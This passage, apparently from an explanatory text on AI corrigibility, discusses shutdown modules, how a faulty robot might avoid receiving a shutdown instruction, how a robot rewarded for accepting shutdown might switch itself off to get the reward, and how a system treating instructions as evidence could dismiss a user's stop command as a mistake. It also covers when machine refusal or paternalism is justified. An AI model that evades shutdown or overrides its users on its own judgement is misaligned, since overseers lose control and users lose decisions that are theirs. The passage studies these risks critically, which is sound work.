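Carey's alternative is to make the robot shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The person can then ask for the safe action and then tell the robot to shut down, which gives 1 if the robot is working properly and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot may still avoid the place where it can receive the instruction. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown can make even a working robot shut itself off to get the reward. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers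 can check thoroughly, within a system that has no incentive to remove or avoid it.

A later discussion, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accepts that the problem is real but replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That is true of Carey's module too. But people need an off switch mainly for when the rest of the system has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the same reward function and prior that may have caused the failure. A short piece of code that carries out one command is also much easier to check than a complete model of what people want.

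Correct code doesn't guarantee that a system will shut down when it should, either. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will do so under conditions that include the person never asking for shutdown when carrying on would be better, and the system knowing what the person has observed. The second condition can fail in practice, because someone may stop a robot over something that only they can see.

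Treating instructions as evidence can make a system more or less willing to defer. An instruction to stop is a strong reason to stop if the system is unsure whether its plan is good and expects the person to be able to tell. It is a weak reason if the system is confident about what the person wants and can explain the instruction as a mistake. Methods that discount biased ratings could supply such explanations. For example, a system that has learned to give less weight to tired raters might also ignore a tired user who tells it to stop.

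### When people are entitled to be wrong

Whether someone has the right to decide is a separate question from how good their judgement is. A doctor generally has to respect a competent adult's refusal of medical treatment, even with excellent evidence that the treatment would help. This holds even though the refusal may be a poor guide to the patient's interest. Overriding someone's choice for their own good is *paternalism*, and it can be wrong even when the person benefits.

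Most ratings don't raise this problem. An annotator who chooses the dangerous bean recipe isn't deciding what to have for dinner, so a developer who discounts the rating takes no decision away from them. It would be different if the developer had asked a representative group to decide what a system may do and promised to follow the result, as in Coyne's authority model. A user's instruction about their own files or dinner also carries some authority, because the decision is theirs.

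*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) considers when a machine could be justified in refusing a command. In one example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go at a green light. If the dog detects a car running the light, it should refuse, because it has information that its owner lacks and would want. In another, a robot refuses a command because the person is an alcoholic, which is much harder to justify if the person understands the risk and has decided to take it. The paper also proposes a chain of command that lets the user override the machine's objection.

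A chatbot could follow a similar rule with the bean recipe. If a user asks for the version without boiling, it should explain the toxin first, since the request may be based on a mistake. If the user then explains that the beans are tinned, it has no reason to object. If the beans are dried and the user wants to risk eating them anyway, the chatbot's evidence about their interest hasn't changed, but it now has a stronger reason to respect their choice. That reason doesn't apply if the user plans to serve the stew to guests who don't know the risk.

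Leaving a decision to the user can lead to a worse result on average. In the deletion example, with the user who makes many mistakes, the assistant gets an average of 0.72 by waiting and 0.80 by deleting the folder at once. A system that treats the user's decision only as evidence would delete the folder at once. A designer who thinks that people should control their own files could instead require the assistant to wait, and accept the average loss of 0.08. This rule would also protect the user if the assistant's estimate of 90% turned out to be wrong.

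A rule like this needs exceptions, such as the toddler in the car, and someone has to decide who qualifies. The system's own estimate of a person's β is a bad basis for that decision, because a system with the wrong model could classify anyone who disagrees with it as irrational. Age or a doctor's assessment of someone's capacity to decide would be a cruder test, but people could check it without relying on the system, and the person affected could challenge the result.
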